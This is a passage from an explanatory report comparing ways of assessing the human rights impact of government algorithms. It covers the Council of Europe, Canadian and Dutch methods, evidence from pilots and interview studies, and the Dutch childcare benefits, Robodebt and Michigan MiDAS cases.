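The team decides whether to go on by considering what the Council calls "zero questions": whether existing methods would solve the problem better, whether the effects will be fair across groups, whether good enough data exist, and whether the organisation has the staff and money to reduce the risks. The housing agency would therefore have to consider its letters and payroll records at the start. In FRAIA, the full comparison with other policy instruments comes near the end, when a project team has usually spent more money and has more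 reason to defend its model.

The team begins engagement by working out who is most at risk and who has the least influence over the design. Team members then consider what their own backgrounds may cause them to miss. Officials with steady salaries, for example, might overlook how a late payment affects someone with no savings. The team then sets objectives, chooses a method, such as one that reaches people without internet access, and carries it out. All of these steps are optional. The Council suggests that the degree of participation should depend on the risks found earlier. This is awkward because claimants may know about risks that the team has missed.

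In the risk and impact assessment, the team looks more closely at how each harm could come about and rates it on four variables.

- Scale is the seriousness of the harm, with special attention to those whom it would hit hardest. Six weeks without housing benefit is an inconvenience for one household and the start of rent arrears for another.
- Scope is the number of people and the length of time. In the housing case that means 1,700 wrongly flagged households a year for as long as the model runs. The Council also wants teams to consider exposure, the share of a group that the system harms, so the difference between 10 and 4 percent belongs here.
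- Reversibility is how far people can return to their earlier situation, and with how much effort. The agency can pay the missing money later, but that won't give an evicted family its home back.
- Probability is the likelihood of the harm, based on data, judgement or both. Wrongful interruptions are practically certain, while evictions are less likely and harder to estimate.

Scale, scope and reversibility together make up severity. The Council sets no formula for combining the ratings and lets organisations use numbers, a matrix or a verbal judgement. It says any method may take account of grave effects on a few people as well as slight effects on many, so the housing team shouldn't ignore evictions just because they would be rare. Being able to choose a method suits very different organisations, but it also means that two agencies could assess the same software with HUDERIA and reach different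 ratings without breaking any rule.

In the mitigation plan, the team first tries to avoid a harm, then to reduce it, then to restore people to their earlier position, and only then to compensate them. The agency could avoid interrupting payments by continuing to pay during a check. Finishing checks in one week would reduce the harm, and paying arrears and late fees would partly restore the household to its earlier position. Compensation might be a cash payment to someone who has lost their home. The plan states who is responsible for each measure and how claimants can get a remedy. The team reviews it throughout the life of the system, especially when the data, rules or use change.

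### Canada's questionnaire: from answers to points

Canada's directive also covers software that only supports a decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. A Canadian federal department therefore could not exempt the housing model by arguing that it only flags claims. The department would fill in the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch.

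The May 2026 version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* contains 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. The questions on data account for 55 points, those on impact for 52, and those on the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision for the other 62. The total is the raw impact score. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover consultation and safeguards such as audit trails and appeals. If a department earns at least 80 percent of these mitigation points, it may deduct 15 percent from the raw score; otherwise it may deduct nothing.

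Suppose the housing model scores 36 points on data, 27 on impact and 35 on the rest. Its raw score of 98 is 58 percent of the maximum of 169, which puts it in Level III, high impact. The department has 61 mitigation points, or 79 percent of those available, so the score stays at 98. If it earns one more point, perhaps by improving its records, it reaches just over 80 percent and can deduct 14.7 points. The score falls to 83.3, or 49 percent of the maximum, and the model drops to Level II, moderate impact, though the department has changed almost nothing for claimants.

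The level determines the safeguards. The table draws on the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* as it stood before the government drafted changes in November 2024. In the 2026 guidance, the type of expert review and the extent of human involvement still depend on the level.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of maximum score | Up to 25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
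| Typical effects | Slight, brief and reversible | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | High, continuing and hard to reverse | Very high, permanent and irreversible |
| Expert review | None | Required | Required | Required, by at least two experts |
| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | Notice and a published description of the system |
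| Final decision | Software may decide | Software may decide | A person must decide | A person must decide |
| Staff training | None | Written documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval | None | None | The department's deputy head | The Treasury Board |

With that one extra point, the department would no longer need a person to make the final decision or its deputy head's approval to start. Most systems won't be so close to a boundary. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps manage the employment insurance workload show a raw score of 30 and 29 mitigation points. It had far too few mitigation points for a deduction, but its raw score already put it in Level I, so it needed no expert review and no notice.

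The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* observes that departments score themselves. They are also instructed to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. A department that has never examined its data can therefore get a lower score than one that has examined its data and found a problem. The FRAIA rule, which assigns someone to follow up on each unanswered question, is clearly better on this point.

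### Should anyone add up harms to rights?

The argument against scores is that, under human rights law, a severe violation of one person's right doesn't become acceptable because the system does well in other respects. Adding up points lets good answers hide bad ones. A Canadian system that got the maximum 52 points for impact and 30 points for everything else would have 82 points, or 49 percent, and the department would classify it as moderate impact. The 20 impact questions are worth fewer than three points each on average, so a grave answer to one of them can hardly change the level.

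Gerards and colleagues order their questions to reflect the legal view. If a team finds the harm too severe to be justified by the expected benefit, it has to stop, even if it has good answers about security or staff training.

The objection is sometimes too broad. Human rights law allows weighing for most rights, and the closing part of FRAIA involves weighing cost savings against privacy. Gerards and colleagues admit that nobody can do this entirely rationally. Julia Straatman of Utrecht University told the Government of the Netherlands (2024) that a team expecting a large impact on rights should ask whether benefits and costs are in proportion. The Council of Europe's zero questions also help a team decide whether benefits outweigh risks. By contrast, benefits to the public don't lower Canada's score, because answers to the risk questions can only add points. In Canada, a low score elsewhere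 can offset a severe harm, and so can safeguards that may have little to do with that harm.

Defenders of scoring rightly point out that scores are easier to compare than verbal ratings. What one Dutch agency rates "serious" another may rate "medium", whereas a journalist can put two published Canadian scores side by side and ask why they differ. A score also triggers duties without further negotiation. In testimony on openparliament.ca, someone who worked on the Canadian directive told members of Parliament that the directive attaches different requirements to different types of harm, and argued for a standard impact assessment. The same witness conceded that departments had looked for the standard they needed to meet and that nobody had developed one. A duty to get expert review is less useful if no one has said what a system must achieve to pass it.

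The reply justifies using a score only to decide how much scrutiny a system gets, not whether it should run. Canada's questionnaire isn't designed to decide whether a system should run, since even one with the maximum score can go ahead if the Treasury Board approves. A department could also keep the points and add a rule that a severe harm to any group sets a minimum level, whatever the total. HUDERIA allows such rules. The housing model would then stay in Level III for as long as the agency stopped people's rent money during a check, however many mitigation points it received.

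## What happened when public bodies used these methods?

The most detailed evidence on how public bodies use these methods comes from the Netherlands. In 2023 the interior ministry paid for a series of trial FRAIAs, and Utrecht University and Rijks ICT Gilde, the government's pool of IT specialists, guided the discussions. Straatman and colleagues, who ran the trials, count fifteen. Participants mostly thought the discussions were worthwhile. It is much harder to tell whether any claimant was better off, and two interview studies of people who build, use or assess such systems do not answer that question either.

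### Finding fifteen cases

The ministry first invited only municipalities to the pilots. Too few applied, so it opened them to other organisations, but the facilitators still had trouble filling the places. Some bodies had never heard of FRAIA. Others had no suitable algorithm, or had one but couldn't get colleagues to support a review of it. Several were keen but had too few staff to start before 2024.

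Eight of the fifteen pilots took place in municipalities, including two in The Hague. Four of the municipal pilots were in social services, the field closest to benefit decisions. The other participants included the tax administration, the Royal Marechaussee (a military police force that guards the borders), the education inspectorate and two provinces. One pilot, with the Open State Foundation, was unfinished when the results came out in June 2024.

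Even volunteers found it difficult to choose a case. Some couldn't tell whether their software counted as an algorithm, or whether it affected a fundamental right. They wanted a short preliminary scan to rule out harmless systems, and one organisation proposed answering the part on rights first to decide whether to complete the rest. The facilitators supported a scan but rejected starting with rights, because the parts of FRAIA depend on each other. They have a point, since a team that hasn't discussed what happens to people during a fraud check may not see that a risk score affects the right to social security. A short scan could miss such effects for the same reason, though it would save a lot of staff time.

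Almost all the organisations brought an algorithm they had already developed or put into use. The teams were therefore checking whether someone had dealt with the risks, and they could end up reopening questions that developers had settled months earlier. This makes the pilots a weak test of whether FRAIA can shape a project from the start.

The participants were also volunteers, described as "frontrunner organisations" in Utrecht University's *New publication on Responsible AI by Data School*. Straatman and colleagues acknowledge that this made positive feedback more likely and made it less likely that a very risky or controversial algorithm would be included. An agency like Sweden's Social Insurance Agency, which rejected a state inspectorate's finding of unequal treatment, would probably not have volunteered.

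### Five hours around a table

The standard pilot took five hours, usually over two or three days, with a half-hour introduction before and a half-hour evaluation after. The last hour was scheduled for the part on fundamental rights. Participants often found that part complicated, so the facilitators sometimes did some of the preparation for them.

Five hours was enough for many cases but too short for others, especially when the team still had choices to make. The two facilitating organisations disagreed about how serious a limitation this was. Rijks ICT Gilde found that the questions often stayed superficial and that teams had time to discuss data quality and performance only in the abstract. Utrecht University thought that deeper investigation was the participating organisation's own job and that the sessions could prompt it.

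Utrecht's view is reasonable only if someone does the follow-up work. In the housing benefit example, the decisive fact was that the model found 300 errors and a random sample found 200, which nobody could discover just by talking. In five hours a team can notice that this comparison is missing and ask a data scientist to make it, but the pilots produced no information on how often such requests led to anything.

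Groups ranged from three to twenty people. In the large groups, a few people led the discussion while others just attended. Participants in these groups who didn't know the case slowed everyone down with debates about wording. Small groups could answer the questions but had nobody to challenge the answers. The facilitators couldn't agree on an ideal size, though they suggested four to eight people as an average.

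The process takes a modest amount of staff time for one system but a considerable amount for many. A five-hour session with eight people uses 40 hours of staff time, not counting preparation or the two or three facilitators who usually attended. Several outside developers said they would have to bill the client for their time. Participants valued the process but thought it would be unworkable to complete all of it for every algorithm that might be high-risk.

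According to the facilitators, participants who had doubted the value of the sessions were always pleasantly surprised. They liked hearing how colleagues in other roles had made decisions, and they said they better understood why rights and ethics needed discussing. Some organisations understood their own algorithm better after its outside developer had taken part, which suggests that officials had been relying on software they couldn't fully explain. One participant said the process had revealed matters that needed action beyond the project.

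Most organisations found some questions unclear, and the great majority thought that a FRAIA and a DPIA repeated each other. Several could not tell when they had answered a question well enough, because FRAIA gave no standard for a sufficient answer.

### Why the facilitators don't call it a test

Straatman and colleagues write, "The FRAIA does not test; it facilitates." If a team concludes that an algorithm harms rights disproportionately, or that the organisation doesn't need it, the organisation has reason to change or stop it. A favourable conclusion doesn't justify going ahead, because the team may have relied on wrong figures or overlooked a group, and nobody outside the team has checked. Rijks ICT Gilde told participants at the start that they would receive no certificate and no ruling on their algorithm.

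Some organisations treated FRAIA as a condition for using certain algorithms. The facilitators worry that teams will then write whatever answers they need to pass. That worry will grow once Dutch public bodies use a FRAIA as their FRIA, because the same document will have to prompt an honest discussion and satisfy a regulator. Teams will have a reason to leave out doubts they expect the regulator to read.

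Straatman and colleagues don't claim that FRAIA catches everything within its own field. Ethical problems that involved no fundamental right came up in some pilots, and some were serious enough that the team had to review the case with the people responsible for it. These problems came up because the discussion had room for them, which is a reason to use a good moderator and to avoid treating the questionnaire as a checklist.

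### Did affected people take part, and did any system change?

At least one citizen took part in the sessions. The list of roles present includes "citizen" and 50 others, most of them officials and people from software suppliers. The list leaves out duplicates and doesn't connect roles to pilots, so the number of citizens could be one or several. It also doesn't show whether the algorithm would affect any of them. Some organisations asked what a citizens' panel would add, which suggests that many sessions went ahead without one.

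Straatman and colleagues do not report that any organisation changed or stopped a system because of a pilot. This is weak evidence that none did. They made the feedback untraceable to individual organisations, and Utrecht University generally had no access to the completed documents. Their evaluation questionnaire covered impressions, improvements to FRAIA and plans for the results, but not whether the algorithm had changed. Some evaluations took place straight after the last session, which was too early to know.

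Muis, Straatman and Kamphorst (2025), in *Responsible AI Innovation in the Public Sector*, draw on the same fifteen cases, so their article isn't independent confirmation. They write mainly for people who will lead such discussions and call for an informal community in which organisations can share practical advice. Their stated aim, which the pilots could plausibly achieve, is for people who decide about algorithms to be well informed and document their decisions well. But they work for the university that developed FRAIA, facilitated many of the sessions and offers a course for trainers, and the ministry that promotes FRAIA paid for the pilots. An independent evaluation would carry more weight.

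The pilots' clearest influence may have been on the questionnaire. Participants had found that it lacked a list of follow-up actions, and the facilitators had recommended an independent discussion leader and better alignment with the AI Act. The 2026 version covers all three. A list of actions could also make later research easier, since an evaluator could return after a year and check which actions the organisation had carried out.

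### What organisations assess without help

The Dutch participants had expert facilitators, which most organisations don't. For FRA's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), researchers interviewed 38 people in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden between summer 2024 and early 2025. Twenty-six worked for organisations that provided AI systems, deployed them or did both, and 12 were experts such as academics and staff of human rights bodies. The systems covered asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits, and the organisations included private companies as well as public institutions.

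None of the providers or deployers assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They checked data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks, and some tested for bias. The assessment was often informal. One organisation that used AI to search for information on asylum seekers' countries of origin called it an "unspoken premise" that the system didn't compromise the right to asylum.

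In public benefits, the interviews covered software that classifies people's health for social insurance and software that transcribes and summarises their conversations with case workers. Five of the eight providers and deployers brought up discrimination without prompting, and five brought up privacy or data protection. None mentioned the right to social security, although one provider mentioned that people might lose income. An assessor who thinks only about privacy and bias may never ask how a household would pay its rent if the software makes a mistake.

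None of the respondents in the law enforcement interviews mentioned the presumption of innocence, although one of the systems estimated whether people who reported thefts and burglaries to the police were lying. One expert said the organisation using that system had done no assessment because it believed the system processed no personal data, but another expert disagreed.

An organisation that deployed software to predict prisoners' behaviour said that two audits had found no bias in the variables it used. An expert on this kind of system said that the software appeared to give Roma prisoners systematically higher risk scores. Both statements could be true, because auditors who look only at a system's variables can miss bias against a group that no variable records. Rotterdam's model, for example, had variables for language but no field for ethnicity.

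The people FRA interviewed knew more about discrimination than those it interviewed for a 2020 report, but this often didn't lead to better assessments. One organisation that used AI in recruitment had measured bias by age and gender, which raised awareness but led to no new process, measure or policy. Many respondents relied on human oversight to limit harm. In most cases, FRA could not establish why respondents had chosen a particular safeguard or whether anyone had tested it.

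In fairness to the respondents, Article 27 didn't yet apply and there was no FRIA template. Two people working on benefits software said they had no clear description of what to do. One provider said customers hadn't shown enough interest in fundamental rights to justify writing internal guidelines, which suggests that public buyers could change providers' behaviour by asking about those rights. FRA doesn't present its sample as representative. The researchers had trouble finding people willing to talk, and organisations with something to hide were presumably the least willing, so actual practice may be worse than the sample suggests.

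### How professionals do DPIAs and FRIAs

Most organisations covered by the GDPR have had more practice with DPIAs, which have been compulsory for risky processing since 2018. Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra (2026), in *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments*, interviewed 26 privacy professionals from 17 countries between February and April 2025. Most worked in industry or consultancy, so the results describe public bodies only indirectly. Some, in countries such as the United States and Canada, did privacy assessments under rules other than the GDPR. The totals in the table vary because not everyone discussed every topic.

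| Topic | What the professionals reported |
|---|---|
| Method | 14 of 26 used one they or their organisation had developed |
| Taking part by people whose data the organisation uses | 11 of 21 said rarely or never; 5 said they involved them |
| Judging whether an assessment is good enough | 12 of 26 had no explicit criteria |
| Publishing the assessment | 10 of 21 said organisations don't; 5 said they do |
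| Experience with FRIAs | 5 of 26 had done one; 16 had not or didn't know them; 5 didn't say |

The process usually starts with a few screening questions to decide whether a full DPIA is necessary. One consultant warned that a broad question, such as whether a project uses personal data, lets people answer no and avoid the assessment. The organisation that screened theft reports seems to have reasoned this way. The consultant recommends asking about specific kinds of data, such as names or fingerprints, which are harder to overlook.

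After that, the professionals describe the data and how the organisation uses them, identify risks, choose safeguards and write up the result. FRAIA brings a team together for this work, but one consultant estimated that in 99 percent of cases an organisation leaves data protection duties to a single person. Several interviewees said organisations often start the assessment too late, when changes are difficult. Six said nobody reviews it after completion. Some checked whether the organisation had put the safeguards in place, while others never found out.

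Those who didn't involve affected people cited cost, confidentiality or clients who saw no need for it. Six consulted an employee council instead. That makes sense if the software monitors staff, but a benefits agency's employees can't speak for its claimants. Only five of the 26 recommended involving the people whose data the organisation uses.

Two of the five professionals who had done a FRIA named their method. One used IAMA and the other used FRAIA, which are the Dutch and English names for the same questionnaire. This is too little experience to show how well FRIAs work, but it does show that the Dutch method is ahead of others in early use.

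Eight interviewees discussed combining the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) with the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), and several wanted to build the FRIA on an existing DPIA to save time and money. They complained of "assessment fatigue" as European laws add more forms. One lawyer favoured enlarging the DPIA but warned against treating the two as identical. A researcher pointed out that the public body or company using a system has to do the FRIA but may be unable to make a powerful supplier fix the problems it finds.

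Interviewees saw many DPIAs as focusing on risks to the organisation, and a FRIA that builds on such a document will start with the same gaps. An agency could at least hold a fresh discussion with claimants before copying anything from the DPIA into the FRIA. Of the 23 who discussed merging privacy, security and human rights into one large assessment, eight mentioned benefits and thirteen mentioned difficulties, including the prospect of a 100-page document.

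The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, introduced a template for data protection impact assessments in 2026. Wairimu and colleagues welcome it as a starting point but doubt that it will remove differences in judgement. One interviewee explained that a good template can make people fill in every field, but only someone with expertise can tell whether the answers are correct.

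### Counting forms and counting harms

Wairimu and colleagues had planned to ask whether an assessment had led to changes in the system, but they report no tally of the answers. One privacy adviser said that they would stop a project if all of it turned out to be high-risk, and a head of privacy said that they block an activity when the risks are too high. The paper gives no case for either claim that an outsider could examine. When asked about benefits, 24 of the 26 participants named advantages for the organisation, such as compliance or a better overview of its own data, and 15 named advantages for the people whose data it uses.

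Interviews and evaluation forms are good evidence of what officials noticed, how many hours they spent and which documents they produced. To show that an assessment prevented harm, a researcher would also have to know what the organisation would otherwise have done. If the housing agency abandons its plan to stop payments during checks, the 1,700 households that would have lost six weeks of rent money will never know they were at risk. The researcher would need the designs from before and after the assessment, and the results for claimants. An agency could keep both designs at almost no cost, but getting the results requires following real cases, including those of people the system did not flag.

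None of these studies provides a count of completed assessments, because none started from a full list of government systems. Such a count would answer the narrower question of whether public bodies carry out the assessments they should. The Dutch cabinet has said that all new high-risk AI and algorithms that the government develops must undergo a human rights assessment, and that organisations can publish the results in the national algorithm register. Because publication is optional, a missing entry could mean either that nobody did an assessment or that nobody published it. An auditor with access to an organisation's files could tell the difference, and the Netherlands Court of Audit has its own framework for assessing algorithms.

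Canada requires federal departments to publish their questionnaire results, so readers can see blank or careless answers. But the results leave out any system for which a department never filled in the questionnaire, and they don't show whether a department that claimed points for consulting people changed anything after hearing from them.

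## Why were the Dutch childcare, Robodebt and Michigan systems not stopped sooner?

In all three cases, a decision system harmed people for years before anyone with the power to stop it did so. Dutch tax officials treated parents as fraudsters for small mistakes in their childcare benefit claims. Australia's Robodebt scheme issued debt notices using a formula that government lawyers had questioned before the scheme started. Michigan used software to accuse people of unemployment fraud, often without any official checking the finding. None of the three governments did anything like a human rights impact assessment beforehand. All three received complaints early on, and most of the delay came after that.

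### The Netherlands: how a €200 shortfall became a €10,000 debt

About 583,000 Dutch households received childcare benefit in 2020. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, published in July 2020 by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), is the fullest official account of how the tax service used nationality. The tax service had to pay within eight weeks, before it could check a claim, and reclaimed money much later, which made the scheme easy to abuse. From 2011 politicians wanted more attention to fraud, and the pressure grew after a criminal group registered people from Bulgaria at Dutch addresses, collected benefits in their names and sent them home with some cash.

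Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves. Suppose a year of care cost €12,000, the benefit covered €10,000, and the parent paid €1,800 of the remaining €2,000. The tax service held that a parent who hadn't paid the full share had no right to any benefit, so it reclaimed all €10,000. If it had reduced the benefit in proportion to the costs actually paid, the parent would have owed about €167. The statute didn't explicitly require full repayment, but officials read it that way, and the Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld their reading until October 2019.

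From 2013 the Dutch tax service used a risk model to help choose which childcare benefit claims officials would examine. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model worked. One of its variables was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and applicants without Dutch nationality received higher risk scores. Part of the model adjusted itself as it processed cases, and officials who reviewed a high-scoring claim could not see what had caused the score. The tax service suspended the benefits of parents whom the model selected and asked them for more evidence, but refused to explain what was missing. It could demand full repayment in one lump sum because of a missing signature on the childcare contract.

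The Dutch government later apologised to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, for saying that the model indicated the likelihood of fraud, when it actually indicated incorrect applications. That makes the treatment of parents harder to defend, since an application could be incorrect because of a forgotten signature as well as a criminal scheme.

Officials also investigated families without using the model. A special anti-fraud team, set up in 2013, looked for organised abuse, and its staff requested applicants' nationalities by hand. In 2014 the tax service stopped the benefits of more than 200 families who used one childcare agency in Eindhoven. Amnesty International accepts that not all the harm came from the discriminatory practices it studied. Removing nationality from the model would have made the selection fairer, but the parents selected instead would have faced the same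 repayment rule.

### Warnings inside and outside the Dutch tax service

Eva González Pérez, a lawyer who represented many of the Eindhoven parents, began contesting the tax service's decisions in 2014. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer in the benefits department, advised in a memo that the department had wronged these parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and members of parliament learned of the memo only in 2020.

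In April 2017 someone told the data protection authority that the tax service was keeping lists of Dutch applicants' second nationalities and checking foreign applicants more often. A similar tip arrived in July. The tax service replied in writing that month, saying it held no data on second nationalities and did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks. In April 2019, 21 months later, the head of the benefits department admitted that this was incorrect or at least incomplete. Inspectors visited the department's offices the same month, questioned staff and examined its systems. According to Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*, the authority's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, said the tax service had put investigators on the wrong track several times.

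The National Ombudsman criticised the disproportionately harsh treatment of the Eindhoven families in August 2017. The affair became a national scandal only after reporters at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws took it up in 2018. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept demanding documents. The parents' case therefore depended on a few people who persisted when officials sent incomplete answers.

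The data protection authority published its findings three years after the first tip. It found that the tax service had broken the law by storing the second nationalities of Dutch applicants, using nationality in the risk model, and using it to look for organised fraud. The last two practices were also discriminatory. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reports that the tax service still held second nationalities for over 1.4 million people in May 2018, although it should have removed them in 2014. A parliamentary committee called the treatment of parents an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned a month later. The authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021). Fining a minister is a weak deterrent because it mostly moves public money around.

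An assessor in 2013 could have found the nationality variable by reading the list of variables. Rotterdam's model was harder to assess because it had only proxies for ethnicity. The authority concluded that a less intrusive method was available, so the nationality variable fails the necessity step of the proportionality test. A tax official might have argued that nationality is relevant because foreign parents must live in the country lawfully to qualify, but lawful residence has no bearing on whether they paid the childcare bill.

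The Dutch repayment rule would have been a harder problem. An assessor who followed a case from the flag to the final repayment demand would have seen that a €200 mistake could cost a family €10,000. Officials would have answered that the law required this, and until 2019 the highest administrative court agreed. The assessor could still have called the rule disproportionate, but only ministers, parliament or the judges could have changed it.

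### Compensation in 2026

By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for compensation and the government had recognised 43,753 as victims, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). Each victim receives at least €30,000, and the average is about €40,400. The calculation includes a quarter of the amount the parent lost, plus €500 for every half-year the problems lasted. In Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), the government puts the cost of the whole operation at about €6.9 billion up to the end of 2025. It has made €11.6 billion available.

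The compensation scheme has made mistakes of its own, both missing victims and paying people who were not victims. The first check failed to recognise 14,805 parents whom officials later accepted as victims. According to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), at least 20,000 other parents received €30,000 or more although they were not really victims, and the ministry paid them despite warnings from its officials. That figure comes from the newspaper NRC, which relied on seven sources and on internal emails and memos. If it is right, nearly half of the 43,753 parents in the official total weren't victims, and the number of families the tax service really wronged is closer to 24,000. The ministry chose generous flat payments because parents had waited for years, and that choice probably led it to pay people who had no claim.

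The delays have continued. By the end of 2025, judges had set the compensation agency 17,937 deadlines for decisions, and it had missed 14,083 of them. A further 8,703 formal objections were still open. The government wants to finish by the end of 2027. In September 2026 its progress letter, available as 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026), described payments for additional damage as speeding up. But a foundation that handles many of those claims was completing about 300 a month and needed to complete at least 675 (Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026)). Sandra Palmen, whose memo the tax service ignored in 2017, is the state secretary who has to speed up the process.

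According to a DutchNews headline, the authorities took over 1,100 children of victims of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal into care, though debt may not have been the cause in every case. The government had promised to reassess all these children's files, but EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported in September that the government would not do so for now.

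In November 2026 a court in The Hague ruled that the State had acted unlawfully towards the three children of one victim of the Dutch childcare scandal. Over eight years the government had reclaimed or withheld more than €200,000 from their mother, who lost her home twice. Van Arendonk (2026) reports in *Rechter oordeelt* that she got almost €200,000 back and had to spend all of it on debts. The judges called the case exceptional even for this scandal and said their ruling does not automatically cover other children. They held that the State could have foreseen the damage to the children. Impact assessments are meant to identify foreseeable harm, and officials could have considered it when they sent the first large demand.

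Parents are still trying to find out what officials wrote about them. The tax service had labelled some as guilty of "intent or gross negligence", which usually meant it refused them a manageable payment plan. On 25 November 2026 the Council of State ruled that the benefits service must give more information to parents it has refused compensation if they suspect they had this label (Raad van State, *Dienst Toeslagen moet meer informatie geven over bestaan 'Opzet/Grove Schuld'-kwalificatie*, 2026).

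### Australia: averaging a casual worker's year

Australian unemployment benefit depends on a person's earnings in each fortnight. A simplified example shows what went wrong with Robodebt. Suppose the benefit is A$530 a fortnight, a claimant can earn A$100 without losing any of it, and every further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. A casual worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. The worker then has no earnings for the other 13 fortnights and correctly receives A$530 in each, so they owe the government nothing.

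The employer, however, has reported only a yearly total of A$26,000 to the tax office. Robodebt divided such totals evenly, here into 26 fortnights of A$1,000. On that assumption, the worker earned A$900 above the free limit in each of the 13 fortnights on benefit and should have received A$450 less each time. The system therefore demanded A$5,850. The agency could add a 10 percent recovery fee, for a total of A$6,435.

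A second worker actually earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hid it while claiming the full benefit for the same 13 fortnights. This worker does owe A$5,850. Both workers have the same yearly total, so you can't tell from the total alone which of them owes money.

Before Robodebt, staff who found a mismatch would usually ask the employer for payroll records. Robodebt left this work to claimants, who sometimes had to find payslips from years earlier. Everyone had a chance to correct the figures, and some people had been overpaid, as the scheme's defenders could point out. But people who had moved house or lost their payslips had not admitted a debt by failing to produce them. The government had to show that each person owed money, and it could not do that with an average of their income.

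The fault in Robodebt was in what officials asked the software to do. The benefit law required the agency to look at what people earned in each fortnight, but officials replaced that test with a cheaper one. The software did as instructed, without arithmetic errors.

### Five years of legal advice

A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, reconstructed who had known this. Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led it and reported in July 2023. Together with the court record, its findings give this sequence:

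- **December 2014.** Lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, advised that debts based on averaging might not be consistent with the law. The Department of Human Services, which wanted to run the scheme, knew that its sister department thought a change in the law was necessary.
- **Early 2015.** The proposal went to cabinet with the statement that it needed no new legislation. The commission found that the responsible minister, Scott Morrison, had allowed cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejects this.
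- **March 2017.** Terry Carney, a law professor on the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that an average was not evidence of what a claimant had earned in a given fortnight. Carney decided four more cases the same way that year. The government didn't appeal, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions at this level, so other claimants could not use them. Carney's appointment ended in September and the government did not renew it.
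- **April 2017.** The Commonwealth Ombudsman criticised how the scheme treated people but did not rule on whether averaging was lawful. The commission found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's investigation.
- **August 2018.** The law firm Clayton Utz concluded in a draft opinion for the Department of Social Services that the method was unlawful. The department left the opinion in draft.
- **September 2019.** The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, reached the same conclusion.
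- **November 2019.** The government stopped raising debts from averages alone. Eight days later, in a case that Victoria Legal Aid had brought for a claimant called Deanna Amato, it conceded in the Federal Court that her debt had no valid basis. The agency had already taken her tax refund of about A$1,700.

An official who read only published sources would have seen little of the legal criticism of Robodebt. The 2014 advice stayed inside the departments, the tribunal's rulings were not public, and the law firm never finalised its opinion. Claimants made more progress when they worked in public. From the end of 2016 they compared debt letters online under the slogan "Not My Debt", and journalists wrote about their cases. When one claimant later sued, the agency cancelled the debt, which left the judge with little to rule on. Legal aid lawyers then looked for clients whose cases a court would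 have to decide.

By the time a Federal Court judge approved the first class action settlement in 2021, the government had wrongly demanded about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. The settlement added A$112 million in compensation to the refunds and cancelled debts. The Royal Commission then uncovered evidence that the 2021 settlement had not taken into account, and the claimants' lawyers went back to court. The government agreed to a further settlement in September 2025, and a judge approved it on 23 June 2026. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people will share A$475 million, an average of A$3,800 each. The scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion in total.

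Some people went without food, and some died by suicide. The judge thanked Jenny Miller and Kath Madgwick, whose sons had died by suicide after the agency pursued them for debts.

Parliament had to pass a special law so that compensation for wrongful benefit debts would not count as income, which could have reduced recipients' benefits. *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* (AAP News) describes the plan, and the bill passed in September 2026. The case is not quite over, because the company that financed the class action has appealed over its own share (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*).

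A team that assessed Robodebt in 2015 would not have got past the first step of the proportionality test, which asks whether the system has a legal basis. But government lawyers had already raised that problem, and their managers found ways around it. If the same departments had carried out a human rights impact assessment, those managers could have left it in draft too. The assessment might have made a difference if the departments had been required to publish it, or to attach the legal advice to the cabinet papers.

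### Michigan: software that decided alone

Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to decide fraud cases in October 2013. The software compared claimants' reports with employers' records. When they differed, it sent the claimant a short questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer used. People who didn't answer within ten days could receive a fraud finding automatically. State law allowed penalties of up to four times the overpayment. The agency could also take tax refunds and part of a person's wages, and some people learned of the accusation only when it did.

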